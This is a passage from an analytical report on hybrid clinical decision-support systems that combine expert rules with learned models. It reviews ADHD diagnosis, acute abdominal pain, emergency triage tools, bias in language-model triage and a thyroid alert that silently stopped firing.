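When several rules apply, the highest-ranking one decides. A patient with high DIVA scores, severe anxiety and a drug problem goes to a specialist, because anxiety and drug problems can look like ADHD. A patient with low DIVA scores gets a "no", however many other problems the questionnaires show.

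The learned model is a decision tree, which can output only "yes" or "no". The system gives an answer if the rules and the tree agree and otherwise refers the patient.

| Rules | Learned model | System |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Specialist |
| No | Yes | Specialist |
| No | No | No |
| Expert | Yes | Specialist |
| Expert | No | Specialist |

Tachmazidis and colleagues tested the system on 69 patients whom the clinic had assessed between 2014 and 2017. Chen, Tachmazidis and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using artificial intelligence*, kept the rules but trained a new tree on 501 patients from 2019 to July 2022, 236 of whom had ADHD.

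| | 2020 study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 69 | 501 |
| Rules alone: correct answers | 35 of 38 (92%) | 166 of 204 (81%) |
| Rules and tree: correct answers | 32 of 35 (91%) | 161 of 193 (83%) |
| Rules and tree: referred | 34 (49.3%) | 308 (61.5%) |
| Accuracy if every referral counts as correct | 95.7% | 93.6% |

Both papers lead with the figures in the last row, although a program that referred everyone would score 100% by that measure. In the later study, 26 of the system's 78 "yes" answers were wrong, compared with only 6 of its 115 "no" answers. The usual first treatment for adult ADHD is a stimulant drug, so a clinic should be much more cautious about acting on a "yes" than on a "no". The researchers planned for a less senior clinician to verify each answer.

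The rules were less accurate on the later patients, and the share of patients they referred rose from 45% to 59%. The expert had not rewritten the rules, so for them the second study was in effect a test on new patients. The earlier accuracy was based on only 38 answers, so part of the fall may be due to chance.

### What the tree added to the rules

In the 2020 study, the tree disagreed with a "yes" or "no" from the rules in three patients, and the rules were right about all three. The tree made the same mistakes as the rules in the three patients the rules got wrong. Adding the tree therefore caused three unnecessary referrals and prevented no errors.

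The 2023 results were only slightly better. The tree disagreed with the rules on 11 of the 204 patients for whom the rules gave an answer. The rules were wrong on 6 of those patients and right on 5, so a disagreement was not a reliable sign of an error. The rules made 38 errors in total, and the comparison missed the other 32 because the tree made them too.

The tree was wrong about 37 of the 204 patients (18%), including 32 of the 38 patients the rules got wrong. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only about 7 patients, so chance cannot explain this much overlap.

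The tree agreed with all 115 "no" answers from the rules, so the clinic could have had the same answers without a learned model. It also missed the six patients with ADHD whom the rules had missed. All 11 disagreements concerned patients to whom the rules gave a "yes". Chen and colleagues report that the finished tree uses only two variables, the DIVA inattention scores for adulthood and childhood. The rules also answer "no" on the basis of low DIVA scores, so the agreement on "no" answers is hardly surprising.

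Changing the order of the rules might help more. If signs of other problems took priority over a low DIVA score, patients with both would see a specialist, possibly including some of the six. The drawback would be more referrals.

Another option is a learned model that does not use DIVA. Chen and colleagues trained such a tree, mainly to see whether the clinic could do without the interview, which takes up senior clinicians' time. In cross-validation it was correct for 62% of patients, compared with 53% for answering "no" every time. That is too weak for a diagnosis, but the tree could still be a useful check if its errors are unrelated to those of the rules. Assuming this, and 62% accuracy in the 204 patients, it would catch about 23 of the rules' 38 errors but also refer about 64 patients whom the rules had judged correctly. The system would then answer for about 117 patients instead of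 193, with 15 errors instead of 32.

The specialist still sees the tree's answer for referred patients. That answer was right for 215 of the 308, or 70%, according to the published counts. A specialist who has seen only the 93.6% figure may give the answer far too much weight instead of treating it as a weak hint.

### Whether the diagnoses were independent

The clinic diagnosed patients in three steps. Patients completed the questionnaires, a clinician conducted the DIVA interview, and a specialist then took a full psychiatric history. The studies counted the system's answer as correct if it matched the specialist's conclusion. That conclusion was not independent of the system's inputs, because DIVA was part of the process that produced it.

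Suppose a patient with ADHD remembers little of childhood and so gets a DIVA score that is too low. The rules and the tree both answer "no". If the specialist relies on the same interview, the diagnosis is also "no", and the system's wrong answer is counted as correct. Specialists also have the psychiatric history, a partly separate source, which may be why they still rejected one in six of the system's answers.

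A stricter test would use patients whose data had not been used for training, and would have specialists diagnose them without seeing the DIVA scores or the system's output. Chen and colleagues scored the hybrid on the same 501 patients they had used to train the final tree. This probably mattered little, because the tree's accuracy was 75.0% both on those patients and in cross-validation.

### The system behind the urgent-care claim

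We can learn little about urgent care from a condition with a three-year waiting list, and the ADHD system is not among the 68 that Ng analysed. Only one of those 68 is a parallel system. It diagnoses acute abdomen, which is sudden, severe abdominal pain that may need surgery. Workneh, Teferi and Kumilachew (2019) presented it at a conference in Ethiopia, in *Knowledge Based Decision Support System for Detecting and Diagnosis of Acute Abdomen*. Ng excluded a second candidate because its paper contained only an abstract.

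One half of the system applies physicians' rules. The other compares the new patient with past patients by cosine similarity, a measure of how far two lists of findings point in the same direction:

similarity = sum of the products of matching entries / (length of list A × length of list B)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take a hypothetical patient with pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and vomiting, but no swelling. Written as ones and zeros, the findings are (1, 1, 1, 0). A past patient with appendicitis had (1, 1, 0, 0), and one with a blocked bowel had (0, 0, 1, 1). The similarities are 2 / (√3 × √2) = 0.82 and 1 / (√3 × √2) = 0.41, so appendicitis is the closer match.

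The program is a learned model only in a loose sense, because it stores past cases but, in this simple form, fits no parameters to them. Fever therefore counts as much as any other finding. A fair test must keep its own patients out of the case library, since a patient compared with their own record has a similarity of 1, and the program simply returns the recorded diagnosis.

Ng gives these results:

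| Task | System | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the pain | 99% | 84% |
| Severity | 66% | 50% |

Ng also reports an overall accuracy of 87.66% but does not explain how it was calculated. It is not the simple average of 99% and 66%, which is 82.5%.

Ng also doesn't give the number of test patients, but the percentages imply a rough minimum. If 99% is a rounded share of patients, there were at least 67, because one error among 66 would round to 98%. With 67 patients, the 15-point lead on cause would be too large to attribute to chance. The 16-point lead on severity would have a 95% interval from about zero to 32 points, so it could be due to chance.

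Severity matters most for the urgent-care claim because it determines who needs a surgeon first. A system that misjudges severity for one patient in three is a poor guide to that decision, even if physicians do worse. Ng also says the system is fast but gives no times.

A study of abdominal pain reported high accuracy as early as 1972. In *Computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, De Dombal, Leaper and colleagues tested a computer system on 304 unselected patients as they arrived. The system diagnosed 91.8% of them correctly, making 25 errors, while the most senior clinician to see each patient was right 79.6% of the time, making 62 errors. More than two decades later, Ohmann, Moustakis and colleagues (1996) wrote that such systems still had high error rates. Their own database, described in *Evaluation of automatic knowledge acquisition techniques in the diagnosis of acute abdominal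 pain*, had 1,254 cases and 15 possible diagnoses. An accuracy of 99% is less impressive with three possible diagnoses than with 15, because choosing among three is much easier.

The Ethiopian study suggests that a parallel system for acute abdomen is feasible and worth testing elsewhere. We can't tell whether the parallel arrangement accounts for the system's accuracy, because Ng does not report separate scores for the rules and the case matching. In the ADHD studies, where such scores exist, the combination was about as accurate as the rules alone.

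### Either, both or a clinician

The third step in a parallel system can do more to change the results than improvements to either part. Suppose that the rules have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Their errors are independent, and 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The rules and the model then sort the patients as follows:

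| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 72 | 18 |
| Only the rules flag | 8 | 72 |
| Only the model flags | 18 | 162 |
| Neither flags | 2 | 648 |

The developer has to decide what happens to the 260 patients in the two middle rows.

| Combination | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either part does | 0.98 | 0.72 | 2 | 252 | 0 |
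| Flag only if both do | 0.72 | 0.98 | 28 | 18 | 0 |
| Refer disagreements | Depends on the clinician | Depends on the clinician | 2, plus the clinician's | 18, plus the clinician's | 260 |

Flagging a patient when either the rules or the model raises an alarm suits a dangerous disease with a cheap follow-up test. Here, 252 healthy people have an unnecessary blood sample taken, and only two ill people go home untreated. Flagging only when both raise an alarm is better suited to cases where an alarm leads to something risky, such as surgery. The diabetes experiment used another variant, which added the scores together and let the rules decide wherever they applied.

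Referral combines the few misses of "either" with the few false alarms of "both", but a clinician has to assess 260 patients. Of these, 26 are ill, the same 10% as among all patients. Suppose the clinician has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and makes errors unrelated to those of the software. The clinician would miss about 3 of the 26 ill patients and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 234. In total, referral would then miss about 5 patients and raise about 41 false alarms. The same clinician assessing all 1,000 patients without the software would miss 10 and raise 90 false alarms.

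Referral is appealing because, on these figures, it yields half the errors with about a quarter of the work. But the calculation assumes that the rules, the model and the clinician make errors independently, and so tend to fail in different patients.

### When errors coincide

The rules and the model could instead have the same sensitivity and specificity as before, but with errors that overlap as much as possible. All 10 ill patients the model misses would then be among the 20 the rules miss, and all 90 healthy patients the rules wrongly flag would be among the 180 the model wrongly flags.

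| | Independent errors | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on either: missed | 2 | 10 |
| Flag on either: false alarms | 252 | 180 |
| Flag on both: missed | 28 | 20 |
| Flag on both: false alarms | 18 | 90 |
| Referral: patients referred | 260 | 100 |
| Referral: missed without a clinician | 2 | 10 |
| Referral: false alarms without a clinician | 18 | 90 |

With the greatest overlap, flagging a patient when either the rules or the model does gives the same result as using the model alone, and flagging only when both do gives the same result as using the rules alone. The referral figures are the most misleading, because a hospital might welcome the fall from 260 referrals to 100 as a saving, while errors among the patients who never see a clinician rise from 20 to 100. A low referral rate can mean that the cases are easy or that the rules and the model make the same mistakes.

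Even moderate overlap between errors can cause harm. Suppose the rules and the model both use a temperature reading, and somebody recorded it wrongly for 5 of the 100 ill patients, so both miss those 5. The rules still miss 20 patients in all and the model 10, and their errors on the other 95 patients are independent. Both therefore miss, on average, another 15 × 5 / 95 = 0.8 patients. The number missed by both rises from 2 to nearly 6, although each part performs as well as before when tested alone.

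Shared labels can do the same damage and also hide it. Suppose doctors have followed the hospital's rules closely for years. The rules miss 20 of every 100 ill patients, and those patients were sent home with a record of "no disease". A model trained on these records learns to classify such patients as healthy. If it learns perfectly, it always agrees with the rules and nobody is referred. A test on the same hospital's records would show a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 80%. The Spanish sepsis study described earlier was open to a milder form of this problem, because the specialists' criteria for sepsis resembled the rules under test.

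A hospital can check for overlapping errors by having clinicians assess some of the patients on whom the two parts agree. Routine use will not reveal these errors, since the system refers only disagreements. In the example, the best patients to start with are those whom both parts flag. If errors are independent, 18 of these 90 patients are healthy (20%). With the greatest overlap, 90 of 170 are healthy (53%). A sample of 30 would contain about 6 false alarms in the first case and 16 in the second, a difference that is easy to see.

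Missed cases are much harder to find. They make up 0.3% of the "no" answers if errors are independent and 1.4% if they overlap as much as possible. A random sample of 100 "no" answers would probably contain no missed cases at the lower rate, and would have about a one in four chance of containing none at the higher rate. A hospital would need to check many hundreds of patients, or follow up everyone who later returns with the disease.

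Developers can also reduce overlap by giving the rules and the model different data, such as laboratory values for the rules and the ECG trace for the model, or by training the model on outcomes that doctors' use of the rules did not determine. Each part may then be less accurate by itself. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many errors the parts still share, so developers should report that number along with the accuracy of each part.

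### What a rule veto guarantees

A rule veto, or guardrail, can block a learned model's proposals but cannot make its own. For example, doctors should not give the diabetes drug metformin to patients with very poor kidney function, so a veto can block the drug whenever the record shows a filtration rate below 30 mL/min/1.73 m².

For patients the rule covers, this is a stronger assurance than any of the combinations above. If the program works and the recorded value is right, the system will never recommend metformin to a patient with a rate of 25, regardless of how confident the model is, whether it has been retrained, or whether its errors are independent of the rule's.

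The guarantee applies only to what is in the patient's record. If the latest kidney test is two months old and the patient's kidneys failed yesterday, the old value can still pass the rule and the drug is allowed. The rule's wording also matters when the record has no kidney test. "Block if the rate is below 30" allows the drug in that case, whereas "Block unless a test from the past week shows a rate of at least 30" stops it until somebody orders the test. The second version is safer but interrupts clinicians more often, and they may start to override it out of habit.

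In *From engineering principles to healthcare practice*, Domingues (2026) tested a prototype with such guardrails on cancer registry data and intensive care records. The rate of contraindicated recommendations, those that a patient's condition rules out, fell from 18% to 6%. Domingues calls this a 78% reduction in guideline violations, but a fall from 18% to 6% is a 67% reduction. The remaining 6% matters more, because a strict veto with complete data and a rule for every contraindication would have brought the rate to zero. Either some cases had no rule, some facts were missing, or the rules did not always block contraindicated recommendations.

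Gaps in a veto's coverage are hard to see because the veto produces a record only when it blocks something. Suppose a hospital's model makes 100 dangerous drug suggestions a year. The rules cover 80 of them, and the necessary data are present for 90% of those, so the veto blocks 72 and 28 get through. The hospital then buys a better model that makes 50 dangerous suggestions a year, but 40 of them involve rare drug combinations that no rule covers. The veto now blocks 9, and 41 get through. There are fewer recorded blocks, yet more dangerous suggestions reach clinicians. A hospital therefore needs to review a sample of the suggestions that passed.

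A veto also can't catch omissions. If the model fails to suggest an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis, the rules have no proposal to block. Catching this requires a rule that can raise an alarm by itself, such as "always alert a doctor if blood pressure falls below a set limit". Adding such a rule makes the system a partial version of flagging on either.

The broader a veto is, the more patients it can cause the system to miss. If the rules in the worked example could block every alarm they did not share, the system would flag a patient only when the rules and the model both raised an alarm, and it would miss 28 patients. A narrow rule that is almost never wrong, such as the "healthy" rule in the diabetes experiment, causes far fewer misses. That rule would seldom have had an alarm to block, so its main benefit would be to protect against a worse model in future.

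Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna describe a less strict alternative, in which the system responds to a conflict with the rules by consulting another learned model instead of discarding the prediction. This can preserve sound advice that a bad rule would have blocked, but it removes the guarantee, since the other model may also be wrong. For a few absolute prohibitions, a strict block is better, as long as the hospital also checks that the rule is still receiving its data.

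## Emergency department triage: combining rules and models under time pressure

Ng's recommendation of the parallel form for urgent care is based on a single system for acute abdominal pain. There is more evidence from emergency triage, which sorts patients on arrival by how long they can safely wait. A nurse usually does this within minutes, before any blood test or scan. Too low a priority (undertriage) can delay life-saving treatment, and too high a priority (overtriage) makes other patients wait longer.

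### The Emergency Severity Index

Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). It runs from level 1, for patients who need treatment immediately, to level 5, for problems that are not urgent. The nurse works through four questions:

1. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now, such as help with breathing? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
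3. How many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous drugs, will the patient probably need? Two or more mean level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
4. If the answer so far is level 3, are the pulse, breathing rate or oxygen saturation in a danger zone? If so, the nurse considers level 2.

The 61-year-old woman with chest pain would get level 2 at the second question, because a possible heart attack is a high-risk situation. The nurse doesn't need her troponin result to decide this.

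The questions are expert rules, but answering them takes a lot of judgement. No number defines "high-risk", and answering the third question means predicting what a doctor will order. According to HealthLeaders, a trade publication, the level combines the first vital signs, the symptoms and the nurse's clinical judgement. According to *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review of uses in healthcare epidemiology, the levels vary greatly between clinicians and correlate poorly with the risk of a bad outcome. More than half of US patients get level 3, which often means a long wait.

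*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits in which nurses mistriaged about a third of the high-acuity patients. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to get too low a priority.

The third question also measures workload more than danger. A patient with a kidney stone may need a scan, blood tests and intravenous painkillers, and so gets level 3. An elderly patient with early sepsis may also get level 3, although waiting is far more dangerous for that patient. A learned model can estimate the danger directly.

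### From three risks to one level

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) evaluated such a model in *Impact of artificial intelligence–based triage decision support on emergency department care*. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how the tool, TriageGO, works. Its inputs are facts that staff routinely record on arrival: age, sex, means of arrival, five vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. Algorithms trained separately for each site estimate three risks:

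- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care;
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next;
- admission to hospital.

Thresholds then convert the three risks into a triage level. Patients with a high enough risk of critical care or emergency surgery get level 1 or 2. For all other patients, the risk of admission determines whether the level is 3, 4 or 5.

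Suppose a hospital assigns level 1 to patients with at least a 20% risk of critical care, level 2 to those with at least a 5% risk, and level 3 to other patients with at least a 30% risk of admission. If the models give the woman with chest pain a 7% risk of critical care, a 1% risk of emergency surgery and a 60% risk of admission, she gets level 2. If the hospital raised the second cut-off from 5% to 8%, she would get level 3 and join the largest group in the waiting room, even though the models' estimates had not changed.

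The software therefore puts the model before the rules (MLRB). People define the outcomes and decide which outcomes can lead to which levels. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level with a short written explanation, and can choose another level. The explanation comes from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one raised or lowered it.

The department as a whole resembles a parallel system, because the nurse can apply the ESI and compare the result with the recommendation. But nurses who see the recommendation first may lean towards it, and a match between the two is then weak evidence that the level is correct. A hospital could test this by having nurses enter their own level for a sample of patients before they see the recommendation.

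Adding a nurse's judgement to a model's prediction does not always improve it. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, triage nurses and a machine-learning model both predicted hospital admission. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Combining their predictions did not improve on the model alone. Nurses may still notice dangers that an admission forecast does not measure.

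### Shorter stays after the tool's introduction

The evaluation compared the 180 days before and after three emergency departments in one US health system introduced the tool. They did so at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The shares for levels 1 and 2 and for patients who left early are calculated from Levin and colleagues' other counts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
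| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Left before a decision on their care | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The main change was a shift from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. Patients at these two levels can often go to a fast-track area, where staff treat them without using a bed. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

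Levin and colleagues also credit the tool with making room for 9.6% more patients, not counting those who left early. That seems too high, because a stay 15.6 minutes shorter would make room for only about 5% more if the departments provided the same total hours of care. The rest may reflect spare capacity or growing demand. The first department's "before" period probably fell largely in the winter of 2020–21, when the pandemic kept many people away from hospitals. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured factors may have contributed to the changes.

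These figures do not measure whether the tool helped nurses to find critically ill patients. The share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell, which is an improvement only if the patients who moved down were not in danger. To find out, researchers have to count the patients who later died or went to intensive care and check how many had been at level 1 or 2. If 1,600 of 2,000 such patients were at those levels before the tool was introduced and 1,700 of 2,000 afterwards, sensitivity would have risen from 80% to 85%, even with fewer patients at those levels overall.

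A hospital has a financial reason to adopt the tool regardless of that count. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. Levin and colleagues estimate that $12.6 million of this was extra operating margin if most of a department's costs stay fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Four of the paper's eight authors, including Levin, work for Danaher Diagnostics or Radiometer. Levin also led the development of an earlier machine-learning triage system.

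### Why an AUROC of 0.874 does not set the threshold

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of new triage technology. It pools four studies of models that predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults, for an average AUROC of 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The likely range for a model in a new setting is wider, from 0.803 to 0.922.

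In four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI-assisted models had an AUROC 0.065 to 0.120 higher than conventional triage. Part of such a lead can come from ties, because AUROC counts a pair of patients at the same level as half right. A five-level scale produces many such pairs, especially if half the patients are at level 3, while risks expressed as percentages produce almost none. A tool like TriageGO loses some of this advantage when it converts its risks into five levels.

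Ashour and colleagues also projected that AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. These figures come from a scenario that assumes how common critical illness is and where the threshold lies, so a department with other patients or another threshold would get different results. In a department with about 165 visits a day, like each of the three that used TriageGO, the projection would mean one or two more false escalations a day and one fewer missed case every two to five days.

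The AUROC alone could not have produced this projection, because many thresholds are possible with the same AUROC. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients are critically ill, and that the scores of the ill and the healthy follow two bell curves of equal width. A model with an AUROC of 0.874 then offers choices such as these:

| Sensitivity | Critically ill patients missed | Other patients escalated |
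|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | about 1,340 |
| 80% | 40 | about 2,140 |
| 90% | 20 | about 3,600 |
| 95% | 10 | about 5,000 |

Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% finds 20 more critically ill patients but adds about 1,460 escalations, or 73 for each additional patient found. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds 140 for each. A better model reduces this tradeoff, but the hospital still has to choose a threshold. The increase in false escalations in Ashour and colleagues' projection also depends partly on the threshold chosen. A model that ranks patients better than conventional triage could often miss fewer patients with the same number of false escalations.

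A hospital can derive the threshold from the harm of each error. Let M be the harm of missing a critically ill patient and F the harm of escalating someone who is not. For a patient with risk p, escalation is better if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which means that p must exceed F / (F + M). If a miss is 10 times as harmful as a false escalation, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 50 times as harmful, the threshold is about 2%.

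This works only if the model's risks are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the patients it puts at 2% risk turn out to be critically ill. A model can rank patients perfectly and still estimate everyone's risk at twice its real value. Ashour and colleagues found that studies often reported calibration incompletely, so hospitals may lack the information they most need to set a threshold.

The harm of a false escalation also depends on the queue. If a treatment bay becomes free every 15 minutes and a nurse wrongly moves one patient ahead of four others, each of the four waits 15 minutes longer. On a quiet night with nobody waiting, the same mistake would do almost no harm, so a fixed escalation threshold is at best a compromise between busy and quiet periods.

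### Red flags first, then a model

Symptom checkers do a kind of triage at home. A person answers questions on a phone, and the software recommends an ambulance, a doctor's appointment or self-care. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested whether decision models could do this. A decision model gives a probability for each answer on a fixed list, so regulators and hospitals can score its answers more easily than a chatbot's free-text replies.

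Bontrup ran 16 decision models on 233 synthetic and 10,000 real cases. The best models chose the correct level of care for 72.1% of the synthetic cases. On the real cases, the best agreement with an existing triage algorithm was 56.1%. Because the algorithm also makes mistakes, a model's accuracy could be higher or lower than its agreement rate. If the algorithm were right 80% of the time, a model with 56.1% agreement could be right in 36% to 76% of cases.

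Clinicians' judgments may not be a firm standard either. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians independently rated a patient-facing tool's triage advice on a six-point scale. They gave the same rating only 17.5% of the time, although their ratings were within one point of each other in 92.5% of cases.

The models did better on the narrower task of recognising emergencies early. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.87 using only demographics, main complaints, risk factors and answers to red-flag questions. These questions cover symptoms that may need emergency care, such as sudden weakness on one side of the body. The 0.87 is close to the 0.874 from emergency departments only by coincidence, since the patients, inputs and outcomes all differ. With an error margin of 5%, the model could classify about half of the users as emergencies or non-emergencies. Bontrup concludes that decision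 models should not replace triage engines but could shorten the assessment.

This suggests a design in three stages:

1. Fixed rules check the red-flag answers. Anyone with a clear sign of an emergency gets that advice at once, whatever a model would say.
2. A decision model estimates the risk for everyone else. Above an upper cut-off, the software recommends emergency care. Below a lower one, it skips the remaining questions about emergencies.
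3. Users between the cut-offs go through the full rule engine.

In this design, the rules decide the clearest and the least clear cases, and the model saves time on the rest. It would probably perform somewhat worse than Bontrup's figures suggest. The model in the test received the red-flag answers of all users, including those with obvious emergencies. In the staged design, the first rules remove many of these easy cases before the model runs, and the remaining emergencies are harder to tell from harmless complaints.

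A single error margin can also cover mistakes with very different consequences. Suppose that 1,000 people use the software and 100 have an emergency. The red-flag rules catch 50 of these and wrongly flag 10 other users. The model then classifies half of the remaining 940 cases and gets 5% of those wrong, or about 24. These errors could all be false alarms, which would send 24 people to hospital unnecessarily, or all missed emergencies, which would be almost half of the 50 that the rules did not catch. Developers therefore need separate error limits for ruling an emergency in and ruling it out, with a much stricter limit for ruling it out.

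Each model also needs its own cut-offs. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the decision model Jev gave 877 answers with a probability of at least 0.90, and 15 of them (1.7%) were wrong. Another model's 0.90 may be less reliable, so a developer who replaced Jev and kept the cut-off could make the software less safe without noticing. Even Jev's cut-off would need to be tested again on triage cases, because answering multiple-choice questions differs from triaging patients.

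Red-flag rules can only catch emergencies that someone has written a rule for. A fixed sequence of questions can miss an unusual emergency that the patient would have mentioned if allowed to speak freely. One remedy is to also let patients describe the problem in their own words and have the model check that description for signs of danger that the questions do not cover.

### When a label lowers a patient's priority

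In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested how details other than symptoms in triage notes affect a language model's decisions. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how the researchers took records from two US emergency departments and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. Alexander's *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (2026) reports that only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. The researchers had three open-source language models choose which patient to treat first.

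With neutral clinical information, all three models performed well above chance at picking the patient who would deteriorate. The researchers then added one of 18 kinds of detail to that patient's record and repeated the test, for a total of 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor changed the choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label shifted choices harmfully with every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

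Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the paired phrases differ in clinical content as well as tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with a note that the patient injected heroin that day. Recent injection carries risks such as overdose and infection, so it might reasonably justify more urgent triage. The result is therefore worrying even if tone explains only part of it.

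A rule based on vital signs, the most obvious safeguard, would catch few of these errors. The patients in each pair looked equally ill, so the ESI would usually give both the same level, and comparing levels would not reveal that the model had chosen the wrong patient. The rule can still limit the harm if the model is only allowed to order patients within a level. A frequent visitor at level 2 may then wait behind others at level 2, but never behind someone at level 4.

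Two other kinds of rule deal with the label. The first runs before the model and can remove visit counts from the text and replace loaded phrases with standard terms. Hiding the whole psychiatric history would be risky, because an overdose or the side effects of a psychiatric drug may be the reason for the visit. A second rule can instead run the model with and without such details. If the patient's priority drops when a detail is present, the software keeps the higher priority or asks the nurse to decide. This check can catch the flips that Jarrett and colleagues measured if the developer has listed the detail in advance.

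Running the model twice could also help with sex and age. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three language models the same symptoms (persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and changed only the patient's age and sex.

| Model | Young women sent to emergency care | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
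| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The models rated the symptoms as similarly severe in both sexes. But they attributed young women's symptoms to a type of raised pressure in the skull that mostly affects women of childbearing age, and recommended an ordinary appointment, while for men they still listed a tumour or other mass as a possible cause. At 65 the difference disappeared. Each percentage comes from 30 runs of one description, so the study shows a large effect for this set of symptoms but cannot show how common such effects are.

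Wong argues that triage software should judge urgency separately from the likely diagnosis. An expert rule can do this easily, for example by sending anyone with a persistent headache and new visual disturbances for a same-day examination. The rule does not take the patient's sex as an input, so it cannot treat women differently. Where sex does matter, as in a possible ectopic pregnancy, a separate rule can raise the urgency for those patients only.

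### Missing facts, hurried checks and safe defaults

Most of the combined systems described earlier used laboratory results, scans or long questionnaires. At the triage desk, many facts are missing because nobody has had time to collect them. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI systems for online consultations, includes written instructions that a system facing this problem should put emergencies first and ask one main question at a time, choosing the one most likely to change its decision. The system must never treat a symptom as absent because the patient has not mentioned it.

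Language models do not reliably withhold an answer when facts are missing, as *Unknown is not normal* found for scores such as HEART. But asking about every missing fact would use up the time the software was supposed to save. A rule can list the few facts that each complaint requires, such as oxygen saturation for breathlessness, so that the software asks only for those.

Time pressure at triage limits staff much more than computers. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), Jev typically took 0.4 seconds per decision, so running such a model twice causes no noticeable delay. A department with 165 visits a day has a new patient about every nine minutes on average, and more often at busy times. A nurse can read a one-line explanation in that time but can hardly investigate it. If TriageGO lists low blood pressure as a reason for higher risk, the quickest useful check is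 to measure it again. Short reasons that name a measurement are therefore more useful at triage than a full account of the model's reasoning. Whether clinicians have time to review the reasons also matters in US law.

Urgency also changes what a system should do when part of it fails. A referral to a specialist, the fallback in the ADHD clinic, is no help if the patient may die within the hour. The developer has to decide beforehand what happens in each case, for example:

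| Failure | Safe default |
|---|---|
| The model gives no answer within a few seconds | The nurse's own ESI level stands |
| A vital sign is missing or impossible | Staff measure it again; until then, the software may raise the level but not lower it |
| The rule engine stops working | The model may still recommend urgent care, but not a lower level |
| A symptom checker breaks off halfway | The user sees that there is no result, along with the signs that require an ambulance |

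When a fault disrupts the triage software, the nurse's ESI assessment is a better default than treating everyone as urgent, because it still separates patients. Treating everyone as urgent may be the safest default for one person at home, but it does not work in a hospital when the fault affects many patients. If a network failure moved all 40 people in a waiting room to level 2, the levels would no longer help staff find the two who could not wait. Relying on nurses' assessments works only if nurses stay in practice, which is a reason to have them set some levels without seeing the software's recommendation.

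## A thyroid alert that stopped firing: how the rule part of a hybrid fails

A triage nurse notices within seconds if the software gives no answer, but it is much harder to notice when a reminder stops appearing for some patients, because the screen looks the same as it does for a patient who needs no reminder. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that failed in this way for more than three years.

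### Code 40 and code 7099

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often makes the thyroid underactive and sometimes overactive. The hospital therefore wanted patients on the drug to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). A simple rule in its outpatient software suggested the test for any patient who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a TSH test in the past year.

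The rule identified amiodarone by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. The alert still fired (appeared on the clinician's screen) for patients already on the drug, because their records kept code 40, but it did not fire for anyone who started later. These later patients would not have qualified for the alert until they had taken amiodarone for a year, so the fault had no effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as some patients stopped taking the drug and others started.

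In February 2013, Wright was demonstrating the software and chose this alert as an example. It did not appear for several test patients who had taken amiodarone for more than a year and had never had a TSH test. The hospital's staff found the outdated code and corrected the rule the next day.

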